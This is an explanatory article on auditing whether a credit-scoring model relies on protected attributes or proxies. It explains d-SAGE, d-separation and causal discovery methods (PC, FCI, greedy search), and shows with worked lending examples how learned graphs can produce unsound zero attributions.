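# Auditing which inputs a model relies on with d-separation in a learned causal graph, and when skipping features is unsound

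## What a reliance audit asks

A reliance audit examines which of a predictive model's inputs drive its output. People commission these audits when a model helps decide something important, such as who gets a loan or a job, and the law or the organisation's own policy rules out certain grounds for the decision. Attributes ruled out in this way, such as race and sex, are called protected attributes. The auditor wants to know whether the model uses a protected attribute or a proxy, which is another input that carries information about the attribute and can stand in for it. Regulation has increased demand for these audits. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) cites New York City's Local Law 144, which mandates bias audits of automated decision systems, and auditing duties in the European Union's Digital Services Act and AI Act.

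For example, a lender might use a model with two inputs, income and postcode. Real scoring models have many more, but two are enough to show the problems. For each applicant, the model f computes a score from the inputs X. This score is the model output, Ŷ = f(X). The lender wants to know the outcome, Y, which is whether the applicant repays. The protected attribute, A, is the applicant's ethnic group, which may or may not be a third input.

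Y and Ŷ have different causes, though they are easy to confuse because training pushes Ŷ towards Y. Y depends on things like borrowers' jobs, illnesses and divorces, while Ŷ is the output of software that the lender could rewrite without changing any past repayment. A fact about Y is therefore no evidence about Ŷ unless something links them.

### Reliance, dependence and contribution

When someone asks whether a model "uses" postcode, they may mean any of these:

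- Reliance: does the output change when somebody edits one input and leaves the others alone? In symbols, the model relies on an input if that input has two values a and b, and the other inputs have some setting r, such that f(a, r) ≠ f(b, r).
- Dependence: does the output carry information about A? Someone who saw only the scores could then guess applicants' ethnic groups better than someone who had not seen them.
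- Contribution to accuracy: does knowing the input help the model to predict Y?

Reliance is a property of the function f alone. Dependence is a property of both the function and the population, so the same software can show dependence in one city but not in another. Contribution also involves Y, so measuring it requires records of who repaid.

Any two of these questions can have different answers. For example, a score can depend on a feature that the model doesn't rely on. One lender scores applicants on income alone, and one ethnic group earns less than the other. The model has no ethnicity entry to edit, but a low score makes it more likely that the applicant belongs to the poorer group. A model can also rely on a feature that its scores don't depend on. Another lender records sex and adds ten points to every woman's score, and women in its pool would otherwise score ten points lower than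 men all along the range. Editing the sex entry changes any applicant's score by ten points, but men's and women's scores have the same distribution, so a score provides no information about the applicant's sex.

A model can also rely on an input that contributes nothing to predicting the outcome. Suppose the lender lowers the score of everyone in the south of the city, although southerners repay exactly as often as northerners on the same income. The score then depends on postcode, which doesn't help to predict repayment once the lender knows the income. Or suppose the file holds both gross and net pay and the model reads only gross. Editing net pay doesn't change the score, even though net pay helps to predict repayment. Some attribution methods will still report that the model relies on net pay, because it is a good guide to gross pay and hence to the score.

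The last distinction is between dependence and contribution. If income predicts repayment and both ethnic groups have the same income distribution, using income makes the scores more accurate without revealing anything about ethnicity. If one group lives mostly in the south, the southern penalty makes the scores statistically dependent on ethnicity without making them more accurate.

Anti-discrimination law makes a distinction similar to the one between reliance and dependence. It separates direct use of a protected attribute from neutral rules that fall harder on one group. Roughly, a lender who treats two comparable people differently because of race has already done wrong, whereas a neutral rule may be allowed if it serves a legitimate purpose that justifies its effect. The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000), which remains in force, covers both. Its Article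 2, quoted in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria* (2015), defines direct discrimination as less favourable treatment on grounds of racial or ethnic origin. It defines indirect discrimination as an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice that would put people of one origin at a particular disadvantage, with an exception for justified rules. American credit law used to be similar. For decades, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, included an "effects test" under which applicants could challenge neutral scoring factors. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the test in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule that took effect on 21 July 2026. A statistically derived scoring system still may not include any prohibited basis except age as a variable. But a neutral criterion now breaches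 the regulation only if it works as a proxy that the lender designed or applied with the intention of helping or harming people because of a protected characteristic. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts development association sued over the rule on 29 October. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes this as the second suit against it.

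### Conditional independence, by counting

The southern penalty example assumed that southerners and northerners with the same income repay equally often. Here is an illustration with a thousand past borrowers.

| Income | Postcode | Borrowers | Repaid | Share repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | North | 400 | 360 | 90% |
| High | South | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| Low | North | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Low | South | 400 | 240 | 60% |

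Someone who ignored income would think postcode informative: 420 of the 500 northerners repaid (84%), against 330 of the 500 southerners (66%). Within either income band the difference is gone. Northerners repaid more often only because more of them earn well. Statisticians call repayment and postcode conditionally independent given income, and write Y ⟂ postcode | income. For any input X_j and any set S of other inputs, the statement Y ⟂ X_j | X_S means that

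P(Y | X_j, X_S) = P(Y | X_S)

for every combination of values that occurs. Once you know the inputs in S, learning X_j as well leaves the odds of repayment where they were. The part after the bar matters, since without income the statement about postcode is false. Real counts never come out this even, of course, and an analyst has to judge whether a small gap is more than chance.

Suppose the lender's model gives each applicant a score Ŷ equal to the repayment rate of their income band, minus 0.2 if they live in the south. The four rows of the table then get scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4. For the same thousand people, Y ⟂ postcode | income is true but Ŷ ⟂ postcode | income is false, because among high earners postcode determines whether the score is 0.9 or 0.7.

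The same example can include two ethnic groups. The first has 400 northerners and 100 southerners, the second has 100 northerners and 400 southerners, and both have the same income distribution within each postcode. The first group's average score is then 0.764 and the second's is 0.536, a gap of 0.228. If the lender drops the penalty, the score no longer relies on postcode, but about half of its dependence on ethnicity remains. The gap is still 0.108 because income differs between the groups.

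Ajarra and Basu measure dependence as the difference in mean output between two groups, with the largest difference over all pairs of groups as the main figure. They keep the sign so the audit shows which group the model favours. For yes-or-no decisions, a zero difference between every pair of groups is equivalent to independence from A. For scores with many possible values, it is a weaker condition, because two groups can have the same mean but differ in spread.

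### What the auditor has to work with

An auditor can best test reliance with query access, which means they can make up applications, submit them and read the scores. For example, they might submit two applications that have the same high income and differ only in postcode, and get 0.9 for the northern postcode and 0.7 for the southern one. One such pair with different scores is enough to prove that the model relies on postcode. The auditor needs no repayment records for this, and needs A only if A is an input. Proving that the model does not rely on postcode is harder, because it might respond to postcode only at incomes the auditor did not try.

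Ajarra and Basu study an auditor of this sort, who treats the model as a black box and chooses queries from a pool of applications without outcomes that represents the population. Every application includes the protected attribute. The model's owner has a reason to restrict access, because an outsider with enough queries could rebuild the model. The owner may also cheat. In their adversarial version, the owner tracks the auditor's running estimate of the disparity and alters answers to hide it. A variant of their method handles this as long as the probability of a corrupted answer stays below one half.

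Sometimes the auditor gets only logs of past applications and their scores. The auditor cannot change a postcode in a past application and see the new score, so they have to compare similar applicants, such as those with the same income but different postcodes. The table above has plenty of these pairs, but with fifty inputs there may be hardly any close matches. If no high earner ever applied from the south, the auditor cannot tell from the logs how the model would have scored one. Outcomes are also incomplete, because a lender learns Y only for people it lent money to.

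Measuring dependence requires data that records A for at least a sample of applicants, whatever access the auditor has to the model. Lenders may not have this data. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* lists limits on collecting protected information among the topics of Regulation B, so the rule that forbids discrimination can also leave the auditor without the data needed to detect it. Tests for proxies have the same problem. Some commenters on the 2026 rule asked the CFPB to clarify whether lenders may use proxy analysis, a statistical technique, to check their own compliance.

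### The procedure in four steps

Of the three questions, how much each input contributes to accuracy takes the most computation to answer. SAGE (Shapley Additive Global Importance), an established method, measures an input's contribution as the average drop in the model's expected error when that input is added to a set of inputs already known. With 20 inputs, each input can be added to 524,288 different sets of the others, and every evaluation requires simulating the unknown inputs from their distribution given the known ones. In practice, programs sample only some of the sets, which makes the estimates noisy.

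Luther, König and Grosse-Wentrup (2023), in *Efficient SAGE Estimation via Causal Structure Learning*, proposed a way to save much of that work. If an input is conditionally independent of Y given the inputs already known, they reasoned, it has nothing to add, and the program can skip the calculation. They call the method d-SAGE. An auditor who adopted it would proceed like this:

1. Learn a graph. An algorithm takes past records of the inputs and of Y and infers a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows stand for direct dependence between variables.
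2. Read independences. A rule called d-separation reads from the paths of the graph which inputs are independent of Y, and given which others.
3. Skip terms. The program adds the inputs one at a time in a random order. Where the graph separates the next input from Y given those already added, the program enters a zero and moves on. Elsewhere it estimates the fall in error by running the model.
4. Report attributions. After many random orders, the program averages the entries for each input and prints one number per input.

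d-SAGE saves time because it learns the graph only once, and reading a separation from the graph takes very little computation compared with the calculation it replaces. On twelve synthetic datasets, Luther and colleagues found that d-SAGE and the ordinary sampling method converged towards the same estimates, and that the share of running time saved was about equal to the share of conditional independences in the data. This would appeal to an auditor with hundreds of inputs, to whom a line in the report that reads "postcode: 0" would look like good news.

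But such a zero comes from the graph, which describes the inputs and Y but does not include Ŷ. The program never runs the model for a skipped term. For the thousand borrowers above, a correct graph separates postcode from repayment given income, so the program enters a zero for postcode whenever income comes earlier in the order, whether or not the lender applies the southern penalty.

Luther and colleagues prove that the skipped quantity is zero when the model is an optimal predictor under squared error or cross-entropy, the two standard measures of loss. But their algorithm accepts any model, and an auditor seldom has grounds to assume that a deployed one is optimal. The quantity also measures an input's contribution to accuracy, while the auditor wants to know whether the model relies on the input. It is therefore unclear whether a reported zero shows that it does not.

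## Reading independences from a causal graph

d-SAGE decides which terms to skip by inspecting a directed acyclic graph. This kind of graph has a node for each variable and arrows between some of the nodes, arranged so that nobody who follows the arrows can return to where they started. An arrow from income to repayment makes income a parent of repayment, and repayment a child of income. A node's descendants are its children, their children and so on.

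Here is a graph for the lender's data:

```
  income    ←   A   →   postcode
    ↓                      ↓
 repayment     →     collection contact
```

Ethnic group (A) affects income, for instance through discrimination by employers, and it affects where people live. Income affects repayment. Debt collectors contact people who fall behind, and they are quicker to contact people in the south, so repayment and postcode both affect collection contact. The audit file records collection contact, but it is not a model input, because the contact happens after the lender decides.

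### From arrows to probabilities

A distribution fits a graph if it is the product of one factor per node, where each factor gives the probability of that node's value given the values of its parents:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ᵢ P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ)

This is the form that Geiger, Verma and Pearl (2013), in *d-Separation*, a 1989 conference paper reissued online, use to define a Bayesian network. For the lending graph it gives

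P(all five) = P(A) · P(income | A) · P(postcode | A) · P(repayment | income) · P(contact | repayment, postcode)

If all five variables have two values each, a full table of their 32 combinations needs 31 free numbers, while the factors need only 11. The factors need fewer because the graph leaves out some arrows, and each missing arrow is an assumption about the data.

The independence from the previous section follows from this product. Summing over both values of collection contact removes the last factor, because it sums to one. Summing over A then combines the first three factors into P(income, postcode). This leaves P(income, postcode) · P(repayment | income), so repayment ⟂ postcode | income.

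An example with a thousand borrowers, 500 from each ethnic group, shows this in numbers. In group 1, 80% are high earners and 80% live in the north. In group 2, both figures are 20%. Within each group, income and postcode are unrelated. As before, 90% of high earners and 60% of low earners repay. Collectors contact half of all defaulters. Among borrowers who repay, they contact half of the southerners and one in six of the northerners, all of whom paid late.

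### Chains, forks and colliders

A path is a route between two nodes that follows the links, regardless of which way the arrows point, and visits no node twice. Information can travel along a path in either direction, and whether it passes through an intermediate node depends on how the arrows meet there.

In a **chain**, such as A → income → repayment, where A is ethnic group, the middle node passes on an effect. Group 1 repays 84% of the time and group 2 only 66%, so ethnic group predicts repayment. Knowing income blocks the path, so among high earners, both groups repay 90% of the time.

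In a **fork**, such as income ← A → postcode, the middle node affects both of its neighbours. Overall, 68% of borrowers in the north earn well, compared with 32% in the south. Knowing a borrower's group, A, blocks the path between income and postcode, so within group 1 the figure is 80% in both places.

A **collider** has two arrows pointing into it, as in repayment → collection contact ← postcode. A path through a collider is blocked until you learn about the collider. Among high earners, 90% repay in both the north and the south. But among high earners whom collectors contacted, 75% of northerners repaid, compared with 90% of southerners. In the south, collectors contact half of the borrowers whether or not they repay, so you learn nothing about repayment from a contact. In the north, they contact half of the defaulters but only a sixth of those who repay, so a borrower who was contacted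 is more likely to have defaulted. *On the Logic of Causal Models* (Geiger and Pearl, 2013; originally 1988) gives the example of a wet pavement. Rain and a broken pipe are unrelated, but if you know that the pavement is wet, learning that it rained makes a broken pipe less likely.

Learning about a descendant of a collider also opens the path. Suppose a debt collector's call sometimes leaves a mark on the borrower's credit file. The mark is evidence of a call, so comparing only borrowers with a mark creates the same kind of false link between postcode and repayment, though usually a weaker one.

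d-separation puts these cases into one rule. In Geiger, Verma and Pearl's definition, a path between two nodes is active given a set S of other nodes if

1. every collider on the path is in S or has a descendant in S, and
2. no other node on the path is in S.

If no path between the two nodes is active, S d-separates them. Otherwise they are d-connected given S.

Two paths connect postcode and repayment in the lending graph, one through A and income and the other through collection contact. The table shows the result of applying the rule to both paths, alongside the data from the thousand borrowers.

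| Known | Path through A and income | Path through contact | Postcode and repayment | Share repaid, north v south |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Active | Blocked | Connected | 80.4% v 69.6% |
| Income | Blocked at income | Blocked | Separated | High earners: 90% v 90%; low earners: 60% v 60% |
| A | Blocked at A | Blocked | Separated | Group 1: 84% v 84%; group 2: 66% v 66% |
| Income and contact | Blocked at income | Active | Connected | Contacted high earners: 75% v 90% |

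The case in the last row never arises under the skipping rule, because a coalition contains only model inputs. An auditor can still create it by accident through the choice of data. If the audit file came from the collections department and covered only people it had contacted, every calculation from that file would treat contact as known, and postcode would seem to predict repayment among people on the same income.

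### Checking a separation quickly

Listing every path is hopeless in a large graph, because the number of paths can grow exponentially with the number of nodes. Geiger and colleagues avoided this by searching for the nodes that an active path can reach. The search is easiest to follow in the later version by Shachter (2013), in *Bayes-Ball*, which sends an imaginary ball around the graph. What the ball does at a node depends on whether the node is in S and whether the ball came from one of its parents or one of its children:

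- From a child, at a node outside S: go on to all its parents and all its children.
- From a child, at a node in S: stop.
- From a parent, at a node outside S: go on to its children.
- From a parent, at a node in S: turn back to its parents.

The rule for turning back handles colliders. If the ball enters a collider outside S from one parent, it continues down to the collider's descendants. If it reaches a descendant in S, it turns back, returns to the collider and leaves through the other parent.

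Suppose the program knows income and wants to know which inputs it can skip. It starts at repayment, as if the ball had come from a child:

1. From repayment, the ball goes up to income and down to collection contact.
2. It reaches income from a child. Income is in S, so it stops.
3. It reaches collection contact from a parent. Contact is outside S and has no children, so the search ends.

When S contains only income, the ball does not reach A or postcode, so income d-separates both from repayment. If S also contains collection contact, the ball bounces back up from there to postcode and continues to A, so both are d-connected to repayment.

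The program expands each node at most once for each direction of arrival, so its running time grows in proportion to the number of nodes and arrows. One search from repayment also tests every remaining input for that coalition. An older method, moralisation, turns the graph into an undirected one by linking the parents of each common child. *Linear-Time Primitives for Algorithm Development in Graphical Causal Inference* (Wienöbst, Weichwald and Henckel, 2025) shows that moralisation is as hard as multiplying Boolean matrices, for which nobody had a quadratic-time method when the paper was written. Geiger and colleagues' earlier estimate of its running time, the square of the number of nodes, was therefore too optimistic. The software by Wienöbst and colleagues runs searches like Shachter's from a short table of rules and works from Python and R.

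### Why the rule can be trusted

A distribution has the Markov property for a graph if every d-separation in the graph holds as a conditional independence in the distribution. *Markov Properties for Graphical Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (2017) gives a theorem that, for directed acyclic graphs and distributions with a density, the Markov property is equivalent to the product formula above. It is also equivalent to each variable being independent of its non-descendants given its parents, which is easier to check by eye.

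The step from the product formula to d-separation is called soundness. Verma and Pearl (2013), in *Causal Networks*, first published in 1988, proved it by adding the variables one at a time and using four simple laws that conditional independence obeys. A small case shows how this works. With the variables in the order A, income, postcode, repayment, the lending graph's missing arrows amount to two assumptions:

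- postcode ⟂ income | A
- repayment ⟂ {A, postcode} | income

The statement in the third row of the table, repayment ⟂ postcode | A, follows from the two assumptions in three steps. First, weak union lets you move A behind the bar in the second assumption, which gives repayment ⟂ postcode | {A, income}. The first assumption is that income is independent of postcode given A, so by contraction, income and repayment together are independent of postcode given A. Decomposition then lets you drop income, which leaves repayment ⟂ postcode | A.

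The population in the previous section fails this test. Its two ethnic groups also had 400 and 100 northerners, but in both groups 80% of northerners and 20% of southerners earned well. Postcode therefore predicted income within each group, contrary to the first assumption. In group 1, 84% of northerners repaid, compared with 66% of southerners. The independence that the lending graph implies given A therefore fails in this population, but the one it implies given income still holds. Adding an arrow from postcode to income would make the graph fit.

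Completeness is the converse guarantee. Geiger and Pearl proved that whenever two nodes are connected given S, some distribution with the graph's product form makes them dependent given S. They built one explicitly, by keeping only the arrows that the active path needs and giving the variables a normal distribution with correlations along those arrows. So no cleverer rule could extract more independences from the arrows alone. (If one variable is an exact function of others, as a model's score is, there are further independences, and an extension called D-separation finds them.)

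Computers have now checked parts of this theory. *A cubical formalisation of conditional independence, Bayesian conditioning, and Pearl's d-separation soundness* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof of soundness. In *Causality and Semantic Separation*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026) do not use probability. They treat each variable as a function of its parents and an unobserved error term, and prove that d-separation is equivalent to a condition on how changes in values spread through those functions.

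Completeness guarantees only that connected variables are dependent in *some* distribution, and the auditor's data might come from a different one. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis, 2026) gives an example in which X affects Z both directly and through Y, and the two effects cancel exactly. X and Z are then independent even though an arrow joins them. A distribution is faithful to a graph if every conditional independence in the distribution appears as a d-separation in the graph, which rules out such cancellations.

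Exact cancellation happens only by coincidence. *Strong completeness and faithfulness in Bayesian networks*, a 1995 paper cited here as Meek (2013), proved that if the probabilities in a discrete network are drawn at random from any smooth distribution, the chance of getting an unfaithful distribution is zero. *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?* (2024) similarly shows, without Meek's restriction to particular families of distributions, that unfaithful distributions are nowhere dense among all distributions with the Markov property for a graph. Meek expected near-cancellation to be the real problem for learning a graph from data.

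### Arrows that the data cannot settle

Different graphs can have the same d-separations. Such graphs are called Markov equivalent. Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, showed that two graphs are equivalent exactly when they have the same links, ignoring direction, and the same uncoupled colliders. An uncoupled collider is one whose two parents have no link between them.

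The lending graph has one uncoupled collider, collection contact, which fixes the direction of the two arrows into it. The other three links can point any way that doesn't create a new collider, and there are four ways to do this:

- income ← A → postcode, with income → repayment (the original)
- postcode → A → income → repayment
- repayment ← income → A → postcode
- repayment → income → A → postcode

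The last of these makes no causal sense, since repaying a loan doesn't change anyone's ethnic group. But no amount of data on these five variables could rule it out, and the answers in the table above are the same for all four graphs.

This helps d-SAGE because many learning algorithms recover a graph only up to equivalence and leave some links without arrowheads. The skipping rule gives the same result for every graph in the class, so the program can fill in the missing arrowheads in any way that keeps the graph in the class. If it produced postcode → A ← income, it would create a new collider at A and leave the class. Postcode would then be separated from repayment given nothing, although northerners repay 80.4% of the time and southerners 69.6%.

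### Which assumption skipping needs

A graph is an independence map of a distribution if every d-separation in the graph is a true conditional independence, which is the same condition as the Markov property. The map may leave out some independences. For example, a graph with an arrow between every pair of variables has no d-separations, so it is an independence map of any distribution. An independence map is minimal if deleting any arrow would stop it from being an independence map.

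Verma and Pearl's early paper describes how to build a minimal independence map. The variables are put in some order, and each variable gets as parents a smallest set of earlier variables that makes it independent of the other earlier ones. The resulting graph can depend heavily on the order. For the thousand borrowers, leaving out collection contact, the order A, income, postcode, repayment recovers the three arrows of the lending graph. The order postcode, repayment, income, A gives five arrows, including one from postcode to repayment, because postcode predicts repayment when no other variable is known. Both graphs are minimal independence maps of the same population.

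Suppose that the lender's model has three inputs: A, income and postcode. They can join a coalition in six orders, which makes 18 terms to calculate. With the lending graph, the program skips seven of them. Four are for postcode, when it doesn't come first, and three are for A, when income comes before it. With the five-arrow graph, the program skips only two, both for A when it comes last. The program takes longer with the denser graph, but every separation it relies on is still true.

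Once the program has a graph, it needs only the Markov property to skip terms, although Luther and colleagues introduce d-SAGE with both the Markov property and faithfulness as conditions for reading independences from the graph. Without faithfulness, the distribution may have an independence that the graph doesn't show, but then the program only calculates a term it could have skipped. Luther and colleagues make the same point about mistakes in the graph, where a missed separation reduces the time saved but a false one can bias the result. Faithfulness matters earlier, when an algorithm learns the graph, because an accidental independence can cause it to leave out an arrow that belongs there.

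A related shortcut is the Markov blanket, the smallest set of variables that makes a given variable independent of all the others. Averin and colleagues define it as the variable's parents, its children and its children's other parents. For repayment in the lending graph, the blanket is income, collection contact and postcode. Postcode is included only because it is a parent of collection contact, a child of repayment that the model never sees. Given income alone, repayment is independent of the model's other inputs, so an auditor who used the full graph's blanket as a list of useful features would keep postcode unnecessarily. Removing collection contact from the graph first avoids this. Because collection contact has no children, removing it does not change any separation among the other variables.

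### Hidden common causes

So far the graph has included every common cause of its variables. Audit files often don't record ethnic group (A), which is then a hidden common cause of income and postcode. This does no harm in the lending graph, because replacing income ← A → postcode with a single arrow from postcode to income preserves every separation among the four remaining variables, even though postcode doesn't affect income.

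Sometimes no directed acyclic graph on the recorded variables will work. Suppose that a randomly assigned training course raises some borrowers' incomes, a randomly assigned housing voucher moves some of them to the north, and unrecorded family wealth affects both income and postcode. The course is unrelated to postcode and the voucher is unrelated to income, yet income and postcode go together. An arrow between them in either direction would add a false separation or lose a true one. Ali, Richardson and Spirtes (2009), in *Markov equivalence for ancestral graphs*, describe a medical example with the same shape, and use a two-headed arrow for the hidden cause:

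course → income ↔ postcode ← voucher

The rule for these graphs, m-separation, has the same two conditions as d-separation, except that a collider is any node where two arrowheads meet, including the heads of two-headed arrows. Income and postcode are both colliders on this path, so the course and the voucher are separated until someone learns both income and postcode.

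## Learning the graph from data

An auditor usually has to infer the graph from records. These form a table with a row for each past borrower and a column for each variable, which for d-SAGE means the model's inputs and the outcome. *D'ya like DAGs?* (Vowels, Camgoz and Bowden, 2021) describes two main families of methods. Constraint-based methods test for conditional independences and build a graph that matches the results. Score-based methods rate candidate graphs by how well they fit the data and search for the best one.

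### PC: deleting links by testing

The PC algorithm is named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, who introduced it in 1991. It relies on the fact that, if the distribution is faithful to the graph and the data include every common cause, two variables are linked in the graph exactly when no set of the other variables makes them independent. Checking every set, as an earlier algorithm by Verma and Pearl did, would take too long, because 20 variables form 190 pairs with 262,144 possible sets each, or about 50 million tests. Huber (2024) explains in *An Introduction to Causal Discovery* that PC saves time by trying only sets of variables that are still linked to one of the pair. It also starts with the smallest sets, so it removes many links before it reaches the larger ones.

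Suppose that the file covers the thousand borrowers, with columns for A, income, postcode and repayment, and that every test gives the right answer. PC then goes through these steps:

1. Link every pair of variables, which gives six links.
2. Test each pair with nothing else known. All six pairs are dependent, so no link goes.
3. Test each pair given one neighbour. Three links go: A–repayment (independent given income), income–postcode (given A), and postcode–repayment (given either income or A, whichever PC tries first).
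4. Try sets of two neighbours. No variable has enough neighbours left, so testing stops with postcode — A — income — repayment.
5. Look for colliders. Where two unlinked variables share a neighbour, PC checks whether that neighbour was in the set that separated them. If it was not, it must be a collider. Here A helped to separate postcode from income, and income helped to separate A from repayment, so there are no colliders.
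6. Propagate directions. PC directs any remaining link that would otherwise create a new collider or a cycle. With no arrows yet, there is nothing to propagate.

The output is a chain of three links without arrowheads, which represents the four equivalent graphs in the previous section with collection contact left out. If the file included collection contact, PC would need to condition on two variables at a time to remove its links to A and income. PC would then find the collider, because contact was not in the set that separated postcode from repayment.

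The auditor can direct all three links by adding one piece of outside knowledge. If they tell the program that nothing causes a person's ethnic group, both links at A must point away from it. The last link must then run from income to repayment, since the opposite direction would make income a collider.

Kalisch and Bühlmann (2008) proved in *Estimating high-dimensional directed acyclic graphs with the PC-algorithm* that PC finds the right links as the sample grows, even when there are many more variables than records. Their proof covers normally distributed data and requires that no variable has too many neighbours and that no dependence is too weak. If the variable with the most neighbours has q of them, the number of tests grows at worst like the number of variables raised to the power q, so PC is fast on sparse graphs but impractically slow on dense ones. The original version's output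 can also depend on the order of the columns. A later version, PC-stable, fixes this by updating the lists of neighbours only at the end of each round.

### What the tests can miss

Each test assumes that two variables are independent given the known ones, and measures how surprising the data would then be. PC deletes the link between them unless the data are surprising enough, so it treats a lack of evidence for dependence as independence. Wrongly deleting a link is the more dangerous error for an auditor, because it can lead the program to skip a term that isn't zero.

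The cheapest test uses partial correlation, which is the correlation r that remains between two variables after removing the linear effect of the known set S. With n records and a significance level of 5%, the program keeps the link if

√(n − |S| − 3) · ½ |ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))| > 1.96

With 1,000 borrowers and one variable conditioned on, the test treats any partial correlation beyond about 0.06 as dependence, but with 100 borrowers and ten such variables, the threshold rises to about 0.21. Zero partial correlation is equivalent to conditional independence for normally distributed variables, but may not be for others. For example, if borrowers in their forties repay most, and younger and older ones repay equally less, age and repayment can have a correlation of zero even though repayment depends on age.

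For categorical variables, programs use the chi-squared test or the closely related G² test. These split the borrowers into strata that agree on all the known variables, and compare the counts in each stratum with the counts expected under independence. With many known variables, the strata have too few people to compare. Ten known variables with two values each make 1,024 strata, so 1,000 borrowers would average about one per stratum. Analysts often cut continuous variables into bands so that they can use these tests, but Averin and colleagues point out that the tests then check the independence of the bands rather than of the original variables. If the bands on a known variable are too coarse, differences within a band can make two variables look dependent, which only adds a link to the graph. Coarse bands on the tested variables are worse for an audit because they can hide a real effect.

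A regression-based test fits a model of repayment on income, adds postcode, and checks whether the fit improves by more than chance would explain. It works well with a mixture of categories and numbers, but the form of the model determines which dependencies it can miss. For example, if living in the south raises repayment among high earners and lowers it among low earners, a model with a single coefficient for postcode may estimate that coefficient as zero. The generalised covariance measure, a newer test, uses any machine learning method to predict both postcode and repayment from income, then checks whether the errors of the two predictions are correlated. It can also miss this pattern, because it averages over all incomes.

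Kernel tests can detect curved relationships and interactions without the analyst specifying their form. Their running time grows with the cube of the number of records, so ten times the data takes a thousand times as long, but faster approximations exist. The analyst also has to choose how close two records must be to count as similar, and setting this distance too large hides fine patterns. Nearest-neighbour tests estimate conditional mutual information, which is zero only under conditional independence. They make few assumptions but need large samples. Averin and colleagues find that nearly every test loses power as the conditioning set grows.

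### FCI: allowing for hidden common causes

PC assumes that the file contains every common cause of its variables, which is probably false for an audit file that lacks ethnic group or family wealth. Fast Causal Inference (FCI) drops this assumption. It first deletes links as PC does, then runs extra tests that condition on sets including non-neighbours, because a hidden cause can make such sets necessary. The larger sets make FCI considerably slower.

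The other change is in the marks at the ends of links. Every end starts as a circle, meaning "unknown", and FCI replaces a circle only when the independences determine the mark. Zhang (2012), in *A Characterization of Markov Equivalence Classes for Directed Acyclic Graphs*, completed the rules for doing this, so the output shows every mark that all the equivalent graphs share.

| Link | How to read it |
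|---|---|
| X → Y | X causes Y, directly or through other variables |
| X ↔ Y | Neither causes the other; they share a hidden cause |
| X o→ Y | Y does not cause X; X causes Y, or they share a hidden cause, or both |
| X o–o Y | The independences settle neither end |

In the first row, two variables joined by an arrow may also share a hidden common cause, as *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (2023) notes. FCI also uses a plain line without marks for links that arise from how people were selected into the data. This could matter for lenders, who have repayment records only for applicants they accepted.

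The training course and housing voucher from the previous section show how FCI detects a hidden cause. The course is unrelated to postcode and the voucher, and the voucher is unrelated to income, so FCI deletes those three links and keeps course — income — postcode — voucher. No test needed income to separate the course from postcode, so income is a collider. For the same reason postcode is a collider between income and the voucher. The link between income and postcode now has an arrowhead at both ends:

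course o→ income ↔ postcode ←o voucher

Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes (2019), in *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models*, work through an example with this structure and add that no method based only on independences could resolve the two remaining circles. Here the auditor can resolve them because the lender assigned the course and the voucher at random. On the same data, PC's rules would contradict each other by pointing the middle link both ways.

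For the original lending data, FCI returns the same chain as PC, but with a circle at each end of every edge. The program can still skip terms by picking any graph in the equivalence class, as it can with PC's output, and then applying m-separation.

### Greedy search with a score

A score-based method needs a way to reward fit without always preferring the graph with the most arrows. The usual choice is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

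BIC(G) = ln L − (k/2) · ln n

Here L is the likelihood of the data under graph G with its best-fitting probabilities, k is the number of free parameters, and n is the number of records. A higher score is better. An extra arrow never lowers L, but it adds parameters, so it raises the score only if the improvement in fit outweighs the penalty for them.

The score is a sum of one part per variable, which depends only on that variable and its parents. Changing the arrows into repayment therefore leaves the other parts alone. This makes it cheap to try small changes, and three well-known algorithms take advantage of it:

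- **Hill-climbing** usually starts from a graph with no arrows. At each step it considers every single addition, deletion or reversal that creates no cycle, makes the one that raises the score most, and stops when none does.
- **TABU search** continues after hill-climbing would stop. It makes the least harmful change available and keeps a list of recent graphs that it may not revisit, which lets it escape from a dead end. At the end it returns the best graph it found. Luther and colleagues used a list of ten.
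- **Greedy equivalence search (GES)** moves between equivalence classes instead of single graphs. It adds arrows until no addition helps, and then removes arrows until no removal helps.

With enough data, GES and PC arrive at the same equivalence class under nearly the same assumptions. For GES, the score must eventually improve when an added arrow captures a missing dependence and worsen when it doesn't. According to *Less Greedy Equivalence Search* (2025), the BIC meets this condition for common models, such as those for linear-normal data and tables of categories, if the distribution is Markov and faithful to some graph.

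In *Extremely Greedy Equivalence Search*, Nazaret and Blei (2025) tested GES on small samples, simulating 10,000 records from graphs with up to 50 variables and two to four arrows per variable. GES often returned the wrong graph, with far too many arrows, particularly when the true graph was dense. The true graph still had a higher score than the one GES returned, so the error came from the search rather than the scoring. Their version of GES deletes arrows whenever that improves the score before it considers adding any, and it was more accurate and about ten times faster.

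### Why a weak arrow drops out

In the lending graph, postcode has no effect on repayment at a given income. Suppose instead that southerners repay five percentage points less often than northerners with the same income, at 85% against 90% for high earners and 55% against 60% for low earners. The true graph then has an arrow from postcode to repayment.

Without the arrow, the program estimates two repayment rates, one per income band. With it, there are four. The two extra parameters cost (2/2) · ln n, which is simply ln n. If the sample reflects these rates exactly and the borrowers are otherwise as before, the comparison comes out like this:

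| Borrowers | Gain in ln L from the arrow | Penalty | Arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.8 | 6.9 | Left out |
| 4,600 | 8.4 | 8.4 | Break-even |
| 10,000 | 18.3 | 9.2 | Included |

The gain grows in proportion to the number of borrowers, while the penalty grows only with its logarithm, so with enough borrowers the gain from a real effect will exceed the penalty. With 1,000 borrowers, though, a graph that separates postcode from repayment given income scores better on BIC, so d-SAGE would record zero for a real difference of five points.

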